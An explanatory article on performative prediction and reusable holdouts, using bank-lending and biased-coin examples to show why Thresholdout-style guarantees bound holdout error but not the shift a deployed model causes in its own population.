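# Performative prediction: testing models that change the population they are tested on

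## Predictions that change what they predict

Performative prediction is a branch of machine learning theory that studies predictive models whose use changes the people or events they predict. For example, if a bank uses a model to score loan applicants and sets interest rates by the score, those rates affect whether borrowers can repay. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that performs an action when spoken, such as "I promise." The theory took its present form in 2020, though economists had argued over the same problem since the 1920s. The standard test of a model uses data from before the model went into use, so it doesn't measure the effects of using the model.

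### The standard test

Suppose a bank wants to forecast loan defaults. Its records come from a population, which in statistics means the probability distribution that generates the data points. Each data point is one applicant, with features such as income and payment history, and an outcome y, which equals 1 if the applicant defaults and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, the bank ignores the features and forecasts the same probability of default, θ, for everyone. A sample is a finite set of data points from the population, say 1,000 past applicants of whom 200 defaulted.

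A loss scores one forecast against one outcome. Under squared loss, (y − θ)², a forecast of 0.20 has a loss of 0.64 when the applicant defaults and 0.04 when the applicant repays. The risk of a model is its average loss on a stated population D, written Risk(θ, D). If 20% of the population defaults, the forecast 0.20 has a risk of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. No other single forecast has a lower risk on that population; 0.10 and 0.30 both have a risk of 0.17.

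The bank sees only samples from the population, so it has to estimate a model's risk. It can't rely on the sample it used to build the model. A real credit model has many parameters (θ is then a list of numbers), and fitting them to a sample also fits that sample's random quirks, so the average loss there tends to be too low. The usual solution is to estimate risk on a holdout, a sample that the bank keeps out of training. With 1,000 applicants in the holdout, the estimate for the forecast 0.20 will usually be within about 0.015 of the true risk, 0.16, and a larger holdout narrows the margin. This holds if nobody chose the forecast by looking at the holdout. Adaptive reuse, which means choosing the next model to test based on earlier results from the same holdout, makes the estimate less reliable.

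### Forecasts that act on their targets

The discussion so far has left out what the bank does with its forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) opens with the example of a bank that estimates an applicant has an elevated risk of default and charges a high interest rate, which raises the risk further. The forecast is self-fulfilling. Traffic forecasts tend to be self-negating. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to that route and fill it, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field.

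Medicine has both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions, and both can make a model's track record misleading. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient dies, the prediction is counted as correct. The paper also describes a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. A high-risk score brings follow-up care, and when that care prevents the return, the prediction is counted as an error even though it helped the patient.

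Sometimes the whole purpose of a prediction is to change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help those students and the predictions turn out wrong.

A prediction can also change the features as well as the outcome. Borrowers who learn what a credit model rewards may alter their payment patterns to get a better score. Kehrenberg and colleagues regard this as the harder problem for the bank. The bank could perhaps deal with the interest-rate effect by forecasting default at each given rate, but strategic borrowers break the correlations that the model learned from old records. This resembles Goodhart's law, the economists' maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Goodhart's law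 doesn't cover every case, though, because drivers who crowd onto a recommended road are not gaming anything.

### From Morgenstern to the fixed-point proofs

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann, thought that effects of this kind ruled out economic forecasting. He wrote a book on the subject during a research year at Harvard, published in 1928. *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014), a history of American forecasters, separates two arguments in it. The first was that the economy was too complex to have patterns regular enough for the curves that the Harvard Economic Service published, a problem that better data might in principle solve. The second was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure." Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes pursuing Professor Moriarty,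 each trying to guess what the other will do while knowing that the other is guessing too. The regress gets worse with more than two people. He later described the book's conclusion a little more softly, as the "virtual impossibilities" of prediction, in a passage reprinted in MacTutor's online biography, *Oskar Morgenstern*.

Two formal replies appeared in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) dealt with prices. They distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may, and asked when a public prediction can still come true. Herbert Simon, in a separate paper, dealt with elections, where a published forecast can draw voters toward the leading candidate or toward the one behind.

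When the forecast is a single number and the outcome responds to it continuously, at least one forecast must come true. Suppose the outcome lies between 0 and 1, such as the share of drivers who take a certain side road, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when the forecaster publishes ŷ. A forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. The gap R(ŷ) − ŷ cannot be negative at ŷ = 0, because no outcome lies below 0, and it cannot be positive at ŷ = 1, because no outcome lies above 1. If R is continuous, so that it never jumps as the forecast changes, then by the intermediate value theorem the gap is zero for some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a pencil line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge, which has to cross the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

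Suppose that drivers in the side-road example react so strongly that R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ. If the forecaster announces that 20% will take the side road, 80% take it. If the forecaster then corrects the figure to 80%, only 20% take it. Repeating this correction never produces an accurate forecast, and this is Morgenstern's endless chain. Yet an announcement of 50% would have come true the first time. Morgenstern was wrong that publication must defeat every forecast, at least where the response is continuous. However, the proof does not give the forecaster a method for finding the right number.

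That gap is serious in practice. Palacio-Vera (2023) observes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know the whole of R, including how far the public will believe the announcement. The correct forecast depends on that degree of belief, so it may exist without anyone ever finding it. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modeled a whole exchange economy under uncertainty and showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction is based on a very narrow class of data.

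There may also be no accurate forecast if a small change in the forecast can make the outcome jump. Suppose every driver takes the side road when the forecast chance of it being full is below 50%, and no driver takes it otherwise. Then no single forecast comes true. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, solves this problem by letting the forecaster randomize. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between announcing 50% and announcing slightly less will be almost exactly right on average, since the road is then full half the time. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can find such randomized predictors efficiently by publishing forecasts and observing the outcomes, however abruptly the outcomes respond. The proof assumes that outcomes are bounded and that predictions affect only outcomes, not features.

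In the same paper, Perdomo warns that a forecast can meet the old goal of coming true and still be poor. If an event happens with exactly the probability the forecaster announces, every forecast is correct. But announcing 50% gives an average squared loss of 0.25, while announcing 0% or 100% gives no loss. Perdomo proves that in some settings a predictor can meet very demanding standards of this kind of correctness and still have the highest loss of all the candidates, when each is scored on the outcomes it would itself bring about.

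### The distribution map

Economists took up the 1954 results, but machine learning theory developed without them and continued to assume that a model could not affect the population. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt changed only that assumption. Their central device is the distribution map D(θ), which assigns to each model θ the population that results from deploying it. The map does not specify how deployment changes the population, so it treats changes caused by interest rates, rerouted drivers and borrowers who make their records look better in the same way.

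With a population for each model, there is an obvious new quantity to care about. The performative risk of a model is its risk on the population that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The model now appears twice, once in the loss and once in the population. Suppose the bank's default rate after deployment is 0.15 + 0.5θ, because a higher forecast means a higher interest rate, and that until now the bank has charged everyone the interest rate for a forecast of 0.10. This explains why 20% of past applicants defaulted, and it means the holdout comes from D(0.10).

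| Forecast θ | Risk on past applicants | Default rate after deployment | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 20% | 0.17 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 25% | 0.19 |
| 0.30 | 0.17 | 30% | 0.21 |

The forecast 0.20 scores best on past applicants, but after deployment it does worse than the forecast it replaced. Only the forecast 0.30 comes true in the sense defined in 1954, and it has the highest performative risk of the three. It is performatively stable, meaning that it has the lowest risk of any forecast on the population it produces, but it is not performatively optimal, which would require the lowest performative risk of all candidates.

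Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list several ways performative prediction differs from the economists' problem. A machine learning model usually has a restricted form, such as a weighted sum of features, and may be unable to forecast perfectly even when its forecasts are kept private. The natural aim is therefore a low loss, and whether the forecast "comes true" is no longer the central question. Predictions can also change features as well as outcomes. These changes come from many individual predictions, each of which may change what happens to one person, rather than from one central announcement about the economy.

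Little follows from the definition of D(θ) alone. If a tiny adjustment to the model could throw the population anywhere, there would be no hope of proving that retraining settles down. Perdomo and colleagues therefore limit how sharply the population can respond. A distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖₂

The distance on the right is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of parameters. The distance on the left is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two populations, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each population is a heap of sand spread over the possible data points, this distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it moves. If 10% of applicants raise their reported income by $3,000 and nothing else changes, the distance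 is $300. It is also $300 if 30% raise it by $1,000.

Raising the bank's forecast from 0.10 to 0.20 raises the default rate from 20% to 25%. This moves 5% of the probability from "repays" to "defaults", which are one unit apart, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.05. Dividing that by the 0.10 change in the forecast gives ε = 0.5. The drivers who respond by R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ have ε = 1, and the all-or-nothing drivers have no finite ε. When ε = 0, the population doesn't respond to the model, and the problem reduces to ordinary machine learning.

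The measure ε has several limitations. It compares whole populations, so it stays at zero if the only change is that two applicants trade places. It depends on the units of the features and parameters. It bounds the size of a response but doesn't give its direction, so a self-fulfilling credit score and a self-negating traffic forecast can have the same ε. In most applications, the value of ε is also an assumption about people's behavior rather than a measurement, because the decision-maker generally does not know D(θ).

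### Memory and outside causes

The basic framework also assumes, for simplicity, that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same population. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But real borrowers have histories. Someone who defaulted under last year's high rates has a damaged credit record when they apply this year, whichever model the bank now uses. Later researchers have built versions that account for this history. In the simpler version, PR(θ) is a single definite number for each model, which an evaluator can at least try to estimate.

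The assumption also excludes changes that would have happened without the model. In machine learning, concept drift means any change over time in the process that generates the data. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish drift with outside causes from drift that the model causes. For example, an aging population changes a hospital's patients whether or not the hospital uses a model, but a system that sorts patients by urgency may itself change who comes in and when. Perdomo and colleagues argue that research on concept drift has struggled to agree on a common language and objective because it allows for every source of change. They avoid this problem by assuming that the deployed model alone determines the population.

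The two kinds of change call for different remedies. Outside drift makes an old holdout stale for every candidate model, and a fresh sample fixes this, at least until the next change. If the model in use has moved the population, a fresh sample describes the population that model produced, and another candidate would produce a different one. The two kinds of change can also be hard to tell apart in the records. If a bank's default rate climbs from 20% to 25% in the year after it launches a model, the bank cannot tell from that figure whether its own interest rates caused the rise, because a recession could have had the same effect.

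## What a reusable holdout guarantees

Even when the population does not change, a holdout can give wrong answers if analysts use it many times. Computer scientists have studied this problem since 2014 under the name adaptive data analysis. Their best-known solution is the reusable holdout, a procedure that limits how much analysts can learn about the holdout from each answer, so that answers stay accurate even when analysts choose new questions based on earlier answers.

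### Tests fixed in advance and tests chosen along the way

Testing a model is a special case of what the field calls a statistical query. The analyst supplies a function that assigns each data point a number between 0 and 1, and asks for the function's average over the population. If the function is the loss of model θ, that average is Risk(θ, D). The obvious answer is the function's average on the holdout. If the analyst fixed the function before seeing anything of the holdout, and the holdout consists of n independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error larger than τ:

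P(|holdout average − population average| > τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²n)

For a list of k models fixed in advance, the chance that at least one answer is off by more than τ is at most k times the bound for a single model. Because that bound shrinks exponentially as τ² grows, the list can be much longer with only a slightly wider margin, and the largest error is of order √(log k / n). With 10,000 data points and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.014 for one model, 0.023 for a thousand and 0.030 for a million.

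This argument fails once the analyst uses earlier answers to choose the next model. Those answers depend on the holdout, so the new model does too, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it. Two queries can be enough to cause a large error. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives an example in which the trailing digits of the first answer encode every data point in the holdout. The analyst then asks about a function that equals 1 on those points and 0 everywhere else. Its average is 1 on the holdout but can be close to 0 on the population.

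Nobody would do that by accident, but Smith also describes an ordinary way of building a model that goes wrong. Suppose a bank's holdout has 1,000 applicants with 1,000 yes-or-no features each, and every feature and every outcome is an independent coin toss. No model can predict these outcomes more than half the time. The analyst tests each feature on its own, keeps the 500 or so that were right more than half the time on the holdout, and lets them vote. On new applicants the vote is right 50% of the time. On the holdout it is right about 71% of the time, by a normal approximation, and with only 100 features it would be right about 57% of the time. (Smith's own figures are slightly lower, at 67% and 55%.)

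Each feature that survived the first step beat 50% by luck, on average by little more than one percentage point. The vote adds up these chance advantages. With k features, their sum grows in proportion to k, while the random scatter of the votes grows only like √k, so the false gain is of order √(k/n). The first 1,000 tests in this example could all have been fixed in advance, so a single adaptive test was enough to produce the false gain.

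Kaggle, a machine learning competition site, scores entries on one test set while a contest is running, then scores the final entries on a second, unused set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports that comparing the two scores frequently reveals significant overfitting to the reused set.

### Less exact answers

The textbook remedy is to collect a fresh holdout for every test. An analyst who can't do that can split one holdout of n data points into k parts and use each part once. But each test then has only n/k points, and the largest error is of order √(k log k / n), which is no better than reusing the whole holdout.

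*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, which first circulated in 2014, showed that an evaluator can do much better by giving slightly less exact answers. If the evaluator adds independent random noise to each average, the number of data points needed for k adaptive queries grows roughly like √k instead of k. Another of the paper's algorithms handles queries that come in r rounds, where the queries within a round don't depend on each other's answers. (The voting example has two rounds.) It needs on the order of r log(k)/τ² data points, and the evaluator doesn't have to know where each round ends. The paper also proved that a procedure can answer a number of adaptive queries nearly exponential in n, but the procedure's running time is proportional to the number of possible data points, which doubles with every yes-or-no feature.

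Bassily and colleagues later tightened the analysis of added noise. The table below uses the resulting orders of error, as Smith gives them. The last column leaves out constant factors, so its values should only be compared with each other.

| How the evaluator answers k tests | Order of the largest error | n = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact averages, tests fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | 0.003 |
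| Exact averages, adaptive tests | √(k / n) | 0.1 |
| A separate part of the holdout for each adaptive test | √(k log k / n) | 0.3 |
| Averages plus Gaussian noise, adaptive tests | k^(1/4) / √n | 0.01 |
| The algorithm for r rounds, with r = 2 | √(r log k / n) | 0.004 |

Hardt and Ullman, and later Steinke and Ullman, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient procedure that must work for every population can answer many more than n² adaptive queries.

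### Thresholdout

Noise in every answer is a burden on the analyst, and most of it is unnecessary if most tests don't overfit. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, therefore give the analyst full access to the training set and protect only the holdout, with an algorithm called Thresholdout. The evaluator chooses a threshold T, a noise rate σ and a budget B. The algorithm adds random noise to T at the start, and then handles each query as follows:

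1. If the budget has run out, it gives no answer.
2. Otherwise it computes the function's average on the training set and its average on the holdout.
3. It compares the gap between these averages with the noisy threshold, after adding a fresh bit of noise for this one comparison.
4. If the gap is within the threshold, it returns the training average, with no noise.
5. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout average plus noise, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.

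The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is 2σ for the threshold, 4σ for each comparison and σ for the average in step 5. The paper's introduction describes step 5 as returning a noisy training average, but this appears to be a mistake. The algorithm box and the proof both use the holdout average, and a training average would not correct the overfitting.

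Suppose the threshold T is 0.04 and a credit model has a loss of 0.10 on the training set and 0.12 on the holdout. Ignoring the noise in the comparison, Thresholdout returns 0.10. The analyst could have computed that number without the holdout, and learns only that the holdout loss is close to it. If the holdout loss is 0.17 instead, the algorithm returns something like 0.168, and the analyst has used up one unit of the budget. Because Thresholdout withholds the holdout average when the two losses are close, its answer can differ from that average by about T.

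The comparison also needs noise, because without it an analyst could find the exact holdout average. The analyst could alter a function on the training points only, moving the training average little by little, and work out the holdout average from the point where the type of answer changed.

The theorem for Thresholdout has a tolerance τ, an allowed chance of failure β and a number of queries k. It sets T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96 ln(4k/β)), and counts a query as an overfit if its training average is more than τ/2 away from its population average. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the population average for as long as the analyst has made fewer than B overfits, provided that the holdout consists of n independent draws and

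n ≥ C · (ln(k/β) / τ²) · min{B, √(B ln(ln(k/β)/τ))}

where C is a constant. Without the last factor, this is the sample size for k queries fixed in advance. The number of queries can therefore be exponential in n, as long as the budget grows more slowly than n². An analyst pays for overfitting and hardly at all for asking.

The constant is large, however. For 1,000 queries, a tolerance of 0.1, 95% confidence and a budget of 10, the formulas in the proof give a holdout of about 17 million data points. If the 1,000 queries were fixed in advance, about 530 data points would be enough. Dwork and colleagues say they don't intend the proof's parameter values to be applied directly. The theorem is better evidence of how the required holdout grows than of how large it should be in a given project.

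The same paper has a second algorithm, SparseValidate, which allows a wider range of tests than Thresholdout but gives only yes-or-no answers, whereas Thresholdout supplies a corrected value when a test fails. The analyst can submit any test of the whole holdout that returns 0 or 1, where 1 means failure. For example, a test could select features on the holdout and check whether they largely match those selected on the training set. The algorithm stops after k tests or B failures. If each possible test would wrongly return 1 with probability at most β on a fresh holdout, the chance that a given adaptive test does so is at most k^B · β.

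### Three routes to the guarantee

The proof for Thresholdout uses differential privacy, which cryptographers devised to protect individuals in a database. An algorithm is α-differentially private if replacing any one data point changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^α. This prevents overfitting because replacing one applicant in the holdout with another from the same population barely changes the distribution of the answers, so the analyst is about as likely to choose any given model. A model chosen this way can't do much better on the applicants in the holdout than on new ones. Dwork and colleagues proved in their paper on statistical validity that if α ≤ τ/2 and n ≥ 12 ln(4/β)/τ², the model's average performance on the holdout differs from its average performance in the population by more than τ with probability at most β.

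Differential privacy suits adaptive analysis because nothing the analyst does with private answers can make them less private. The proof therefore needs no assumptions about how the analyst thinks. The privacy parameters of successive answers also add up predictably. For Thresholdout as a whole, α is 2B/(σn), which depends on the number of queries only through the choice of σ.

A counting argument gives a similar result without privacy. If the answers so far fit into b bits, they have at most 2^b possible values, so a given analyst has at most 2^b possible next queries. Each of those queries would fail on a fresh holdout with a small probability β, so the chance of failure is at most 2^b · β. With 10,000 data points and a tolerance of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a β of about 4 × 10⁻²², and with 20 bits of answers the bound is still only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

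Thresholdout's answers have a short description because the analyst already knows the training averages. A record of the answers only has to list which queries overfitted and their corrected values. If at most B of the k queries overfit and corrected values are rounded to the nearest multiple of τ, there are roughly (k/τ)^B possible records. A holdout of order B ln(k/τ)/τ² is large enough for a union bound over all of them, and this size is close to the first of the two bounds in the theorem. SparseValidate relies on the same argument.

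Dwork and colleagues combined the two arguments in their holdout paper using a quantity called max-information. The answers carry at most b bits of max-information if seeing them never makes any particular holdout more than 2^b times as probable as it was before. Any bad event that has probability p on a fresh holdout then has probability at most 2^b · p under adaptive reuse. Short descriptions have low max-information, apart from a small chance of failure. An α-differentially private algorithm has at most about 1.44αn bits, or about 2.9B/σ for Thresholdout. The Thresholdout bound doesn't grow with n, while the probability of a bad average on a fresh holdout shrinks exponentially with n, so a large enough holdout keeps that probability small under adaptive reuse too. The bits from successive steps add up, so an analyst can use private algorithms for some steps and short answers for others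 without losing the guarantee.

### The synthetic experiment

The holdout paper also tests the method on artificial data. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 data points with 10,000 attributes, all drawn independently from a normal distribution, and each label was set by a coin toss. The simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero on both. It then built a classifier from the kept attributes with the strongest correlations on the training set, adding or subtracting each one according to the sign of its correlation.

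With 500 attributes and an ordinary holdout, the classifier's reported accuracy averaged over 63% on both the training and holdout sets across 100 runs, but its true accuracy was 50%. The agreement between the two sets is worrying because an analyst would normally take it as proof that the model had not overfitted. When the analyst could use the holdout only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy differed from the true accuracy by no more than the threshold of 0.04.

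A method that revealed nothing about the holdout could also pass this test, so the researchers ran a second version with a real signal, shifting the averages of 20 attributes by 0.06 in the direction of the label. The best possible classifier for such data is right about 61% of the time, which is lower than the accuracy the ordinary holdout had reported for pure noise. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier and did not overfit.

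These runs used Gaussian noise instead of Laplace noise, and a lower threshold and noise level than the proof requires. They therefore show that the method can work well when the theorem's conditions aren't met, at least against one simple strategy, but they don't test the theorem.

### Results since 2015

Thresholdout is not the best choice for every analysis. In *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024) compared it with data splitting and Gaussian noise. Splitting worked best when an analyst ran 400 queries and then one more that depended on all of them, while Gaussian noise worked better when each of 400 queries depended on the earlier ones. Because the best method depends on the number of rounds of dependent queries, they built a tool that computes an upper limit on that number from an analysis's code before it runs.

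*Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) found that an evaluator doesn't need to add noise if each query sees only a random part of the data and returns few bits, because the random choice of data points provides enough noise. But the procedure still needs some randomness. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proved, with an argument obtained using ChatGPT, that an attacker can make any deterministic procedure fail after about n log n queries, whereas randomized procedures can handle about n².

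The attack works because a deterministic procedure uses no secret randomness, so the attacker can compute how it would respond with any given holdout. The attacker keeps a list of every holdout consistent with the answers so far and looks for a query whose answer must eliminate a constant fraction of the list. Eventually the attacker knows the holdout and can ask about a function that overfits it badly. This requires unlimited computing power. Against an analyst with ordinary computers, Cohen and colleagues show that a deterministic procedure can also answer about n² queries, by extracting a few random bits from the sample and stretching them with a pseudorandom generator.

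Prior knowledge of the population can get around the n² limit. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) gives an efficient procedure whose required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. It requires a known reference distribution, and no data point can be more than a fixed number of times as likely in the population as in the reference. A bank would meet this condition if it could generate applicants' features from a known distribution and only the rule linking features to default were unknown. That is realistic in simulations and designed experiments, but less so for loan applicants.

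### The premises

The Thresholdout theorem assumes independent draws. This is a strong assumption for loan records from a single year, because all the borrowers lived through the same economy. The counting argument doesn't require independence and works for any distribution over whole datasets. The basic link between differential privacy and max-information also holds for any such distribution, but with weaker bounds.

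Correlation between data points can still make a question unanswerable. In *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) give the example of a dataset in which every value is ½. It could come from a source that produces all ½s half the time and all zeros otherwise, or from one that produces all ½s half the time and all ones otherwise, so the true average could be ¼ or ¾. They therefore consider only queries whose average on a fresh dataset would usually be close to the true average. Even then, with n data points, procedures that add noise from a fixed distribution can answer only about n adaptive queries, compared with about n² when the data points are independent. Although the data points may depend on each other, the distribution over datasets is fixed before the first query.

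The guarantees rest on three premises:

1. There is one dataset. It comes from one distribution, in a single draw, and stays the same throughout the analysis. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) still describes the problem in these terms, with a dataset that may be static and an analyst whose questions change.
2. Every query is a function of the data. The analyst can use all earlier answers to choose the function, but asking about it changes neither the data nor the distribution.
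3. The conclusion is about the distribution that the dataset came from. For a model θ, this means Risk(θ, D) with the same D for every candidate, which is also the risk after deployment only if deployment leaves D unchanged.

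## Why the guarantee does not cover a model that moves its population

A bank that tests a new credit model on a reusable holdout learns, to within a known margin, how well the model would have done on past applicants. But the bank needs to know how well the model will do on future applicants, who will pay the interest rates it sets. If the model changes the population, the two results differ, and protecting the holdout from reuse does not affect that difference.

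### Two errors in one estimate

Let φ be the model in use when the bank drew its holdout, so that the holdout is a sample from D(φ). Let θ be a candidate that the bank may deploy next, and let A(θ) be the answer that the holdout procedure returns for θ. The bank wants to know PR(θ), so its error is

PR(θ) − A(θ) = [Risk(θ, D(φ)) − A(θ)] + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The right-hand side adds Risk(θ, D(φ)) and then subtracts it, so the equation holds for every model, loss and population. The left bracket is the holdout error, the gap between the answer and the model's risk on the population the holdout came from. The right bracket is the deployment shift, the change in the model's risk when its own population replaces the old one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk the same way, without the holdout, and call the equation a tautology. They use it to separate reaching a low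 loss by predicting people well from reaching it by moving them to where they are easier to predict.

The Thresholdout theorem keeps the holdout error within τ with high probability, provided that the holdout is large enough and the budget has not run out. It doesn't bound the deployment shift, which is a difference between two population averages. For a given model, that difference doesn't depend on the sample, so a larger holdout, fewer queries or more noise can't reduce it. If the bank fixed a single model in advance and tested it once on an infinitely large holdout, the holdout error would be zero, but the deployment shift would be as large as before. Adaptive reuse affects the shift only indirectly, because a long search may lead the analyst to a model that is further from φ and moves the population more.

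In the bank example, the forecast 0.20 had a risk of 0.16 on past applicants and 0.19 after deployment. Even if a holdout procedure had estimated the risk on past applicants exactly, the bank would still have underestimated its loss after deployment by 0.03.

The theorem remains true in such a case, but it is about D(φ), and deploying θ replaces D(φ) with D(θ). The usual wording makes this easy to miss. Dwork and colleagues describe the holdout as a way to estimate accuracy on "the true distribution," which suggests there is only one. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), a blog post about the method, refers more exactly to "the underlying distribution from which the data were drawn."

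Thresholdout can't detect the shift either, because the training set and the holdout normally both come from D(φ). A model that will move the population a long way can have the same average loss on both. The algorithm then returns the training average, which correctly indicates that the model hasn't overfitted. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) treats overfitting and the population shift as separate sources of error, and proves a bound for the shift before bounding the total error. In its setting, the model can also change the sample itself, as it might in a pilot.

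### How large the shift can be

Two assumptions together limit the deployment shift: the distribution map has sensitivity ε, and the loss is L-Lipschitz in the data. The second assumption means that moving a data point by a distance d changes the model's loss on it by at most L·d. In the bank example, changing an applicant's outcome from 0 to 1 changes the squared loss from θ² to (1 − θ)², a difference of |1 − 2θ|, so L is 0.6 for the forecast 0.20.

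The bound follows from the picture of populations as heaps of sand. Take the cheapest plan for turning the heap D(φ) into the heap D(θ), and consider one grain that moves from z to z′. The model's loss on that grain changes by at most L‖z − z′‖. Averaged over all the grains, the loss changes by at most L times the average distance moved, and for the cheapest plan that average is the Wasserstein-1 distance. So

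|Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))| ≤ L · W₁(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ L · ε · ‖θ − φ‖₂

Perdomo and colleagues use this inequality, a consequence of a result known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, in several of their proofs. Combined with the holdout guarantee, it limits the bank's total error:

|PR(θ) − A(θ)| ≤ τ + L · ε · ‖θ − φ‖₂

Collecting more data makes τ smaller but doesn't change the other term. For the forecast 0.20, that term is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03, which is exactly the shift the bank would see. For 0.30, it is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is also the exact shift. For 0.10, the forecast already in use, the distance and the shift are both zero. The old holdout therefore remains a valid test of the model the bank had deployed when it drew the sample, as long as nothing else has changed.

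The inequality also implies that if one candidate beats another on the holdout by more than 2τ plus the shift bounds of both candidates, it will have the lower performative risk. Models that make small changes to an existing one often have small shift bounds, but their losses also tend to differ little, so they may not meet this condition.

The bound is hard to use in practice because it requires a value for ε, which the bank can't estimate from the holdout. All the holdout data come from a single deployment, and ε describes what happens when the deployed model changes. Also, two neural networks can make identical predictions with very different parameters, so ‖θ − φ‖ and the bound may be large even though switching from one network to the other changes nothing.

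A further problem is that the bound above doesn't apply to a first deployment unless the old practice can be written as a model of the same kind. If loan officers used to set interest rates by judgment, there was no model φ, so the distance between θ and φ has no meaning. The deployment shift is still just as real for a first model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues don't consider the case in which no system is in use. The paper therefore uses one variable for whether a system is deployed and another for its parameters, and defines a "deployment effect" that compares the situations before and after deployment.

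### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues also give the example of a biased coin, in which the test can err in either direction. Each toss comes with a feature X, which is either +1 or −1, and the outcome Y is 1 for heads. A model with parameter θ forecasts that the probability of heads is ½ + θX. The actual probability is

½ + μX + εθX

Here μ measures how much the feature reveals about the coin, and ε measures how strongly the coin responds to the forecast. A positive ε makes forecasts partly self-fulfilling, and a negative ε makes them partly self-negating. The sensitivity of this distribution map is |ε|.

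Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2, and the evaluator drew the holdout while θ = 0 was in use. Every forecast was then 50%, and the coin came up heads 70% of the time when X was +1 and 30% when X was −1.

Whenever the coin's probability of heads is ½ + sX for some number s, the average squared loss of model θ has two parts. The coin's own randomness contributes ¼ − s², and the forecast's distance from the true probability contributes (s − θ)². Their sum is 0.25 − 2sθ + θ². In the holdout's population s is 0.2, and after θ is deployed s is 0.2 + 0.2θ, so

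Risk(θ, D(0)) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + θ²

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

The table gives the results for three models, and its last column repeats the calculation for ε = −0.2.

| θ | Risk on the holdout's population | Performative risk if ε = 0.2 | Performative risk if ε = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 0.210 | 0.194 | 0.226 |
| 1/3 | 0.228 | 0.183 | 0.272 |

With ε = 0.2, the ranking of the two new models reverses. The model θ = 0.2 has the lowest risk of all models on the holdout's population, but θ = 1/3 does better once deployed and is the performatively optimal model. Its more extreme forecasts make the coin more one-sided and therefore easier to predict, which outweighs its larger forecast error. When X is +1, θ = 1/3 forecasts heads with a probability of 83% for a coin whose probability is 77%, while θ = 0.2 forecasts 70% for a coin whose probability is 74%.

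With ε = −0.2, both new models perform worse after deployment than in their tests. On the holdout's population, the model θ = 1/3 has a loss of 0.228, lower than the constant 50% forecast's 0.250. After deployment, the model's loss is 0.272, while the constant forecast's is still 0.250.

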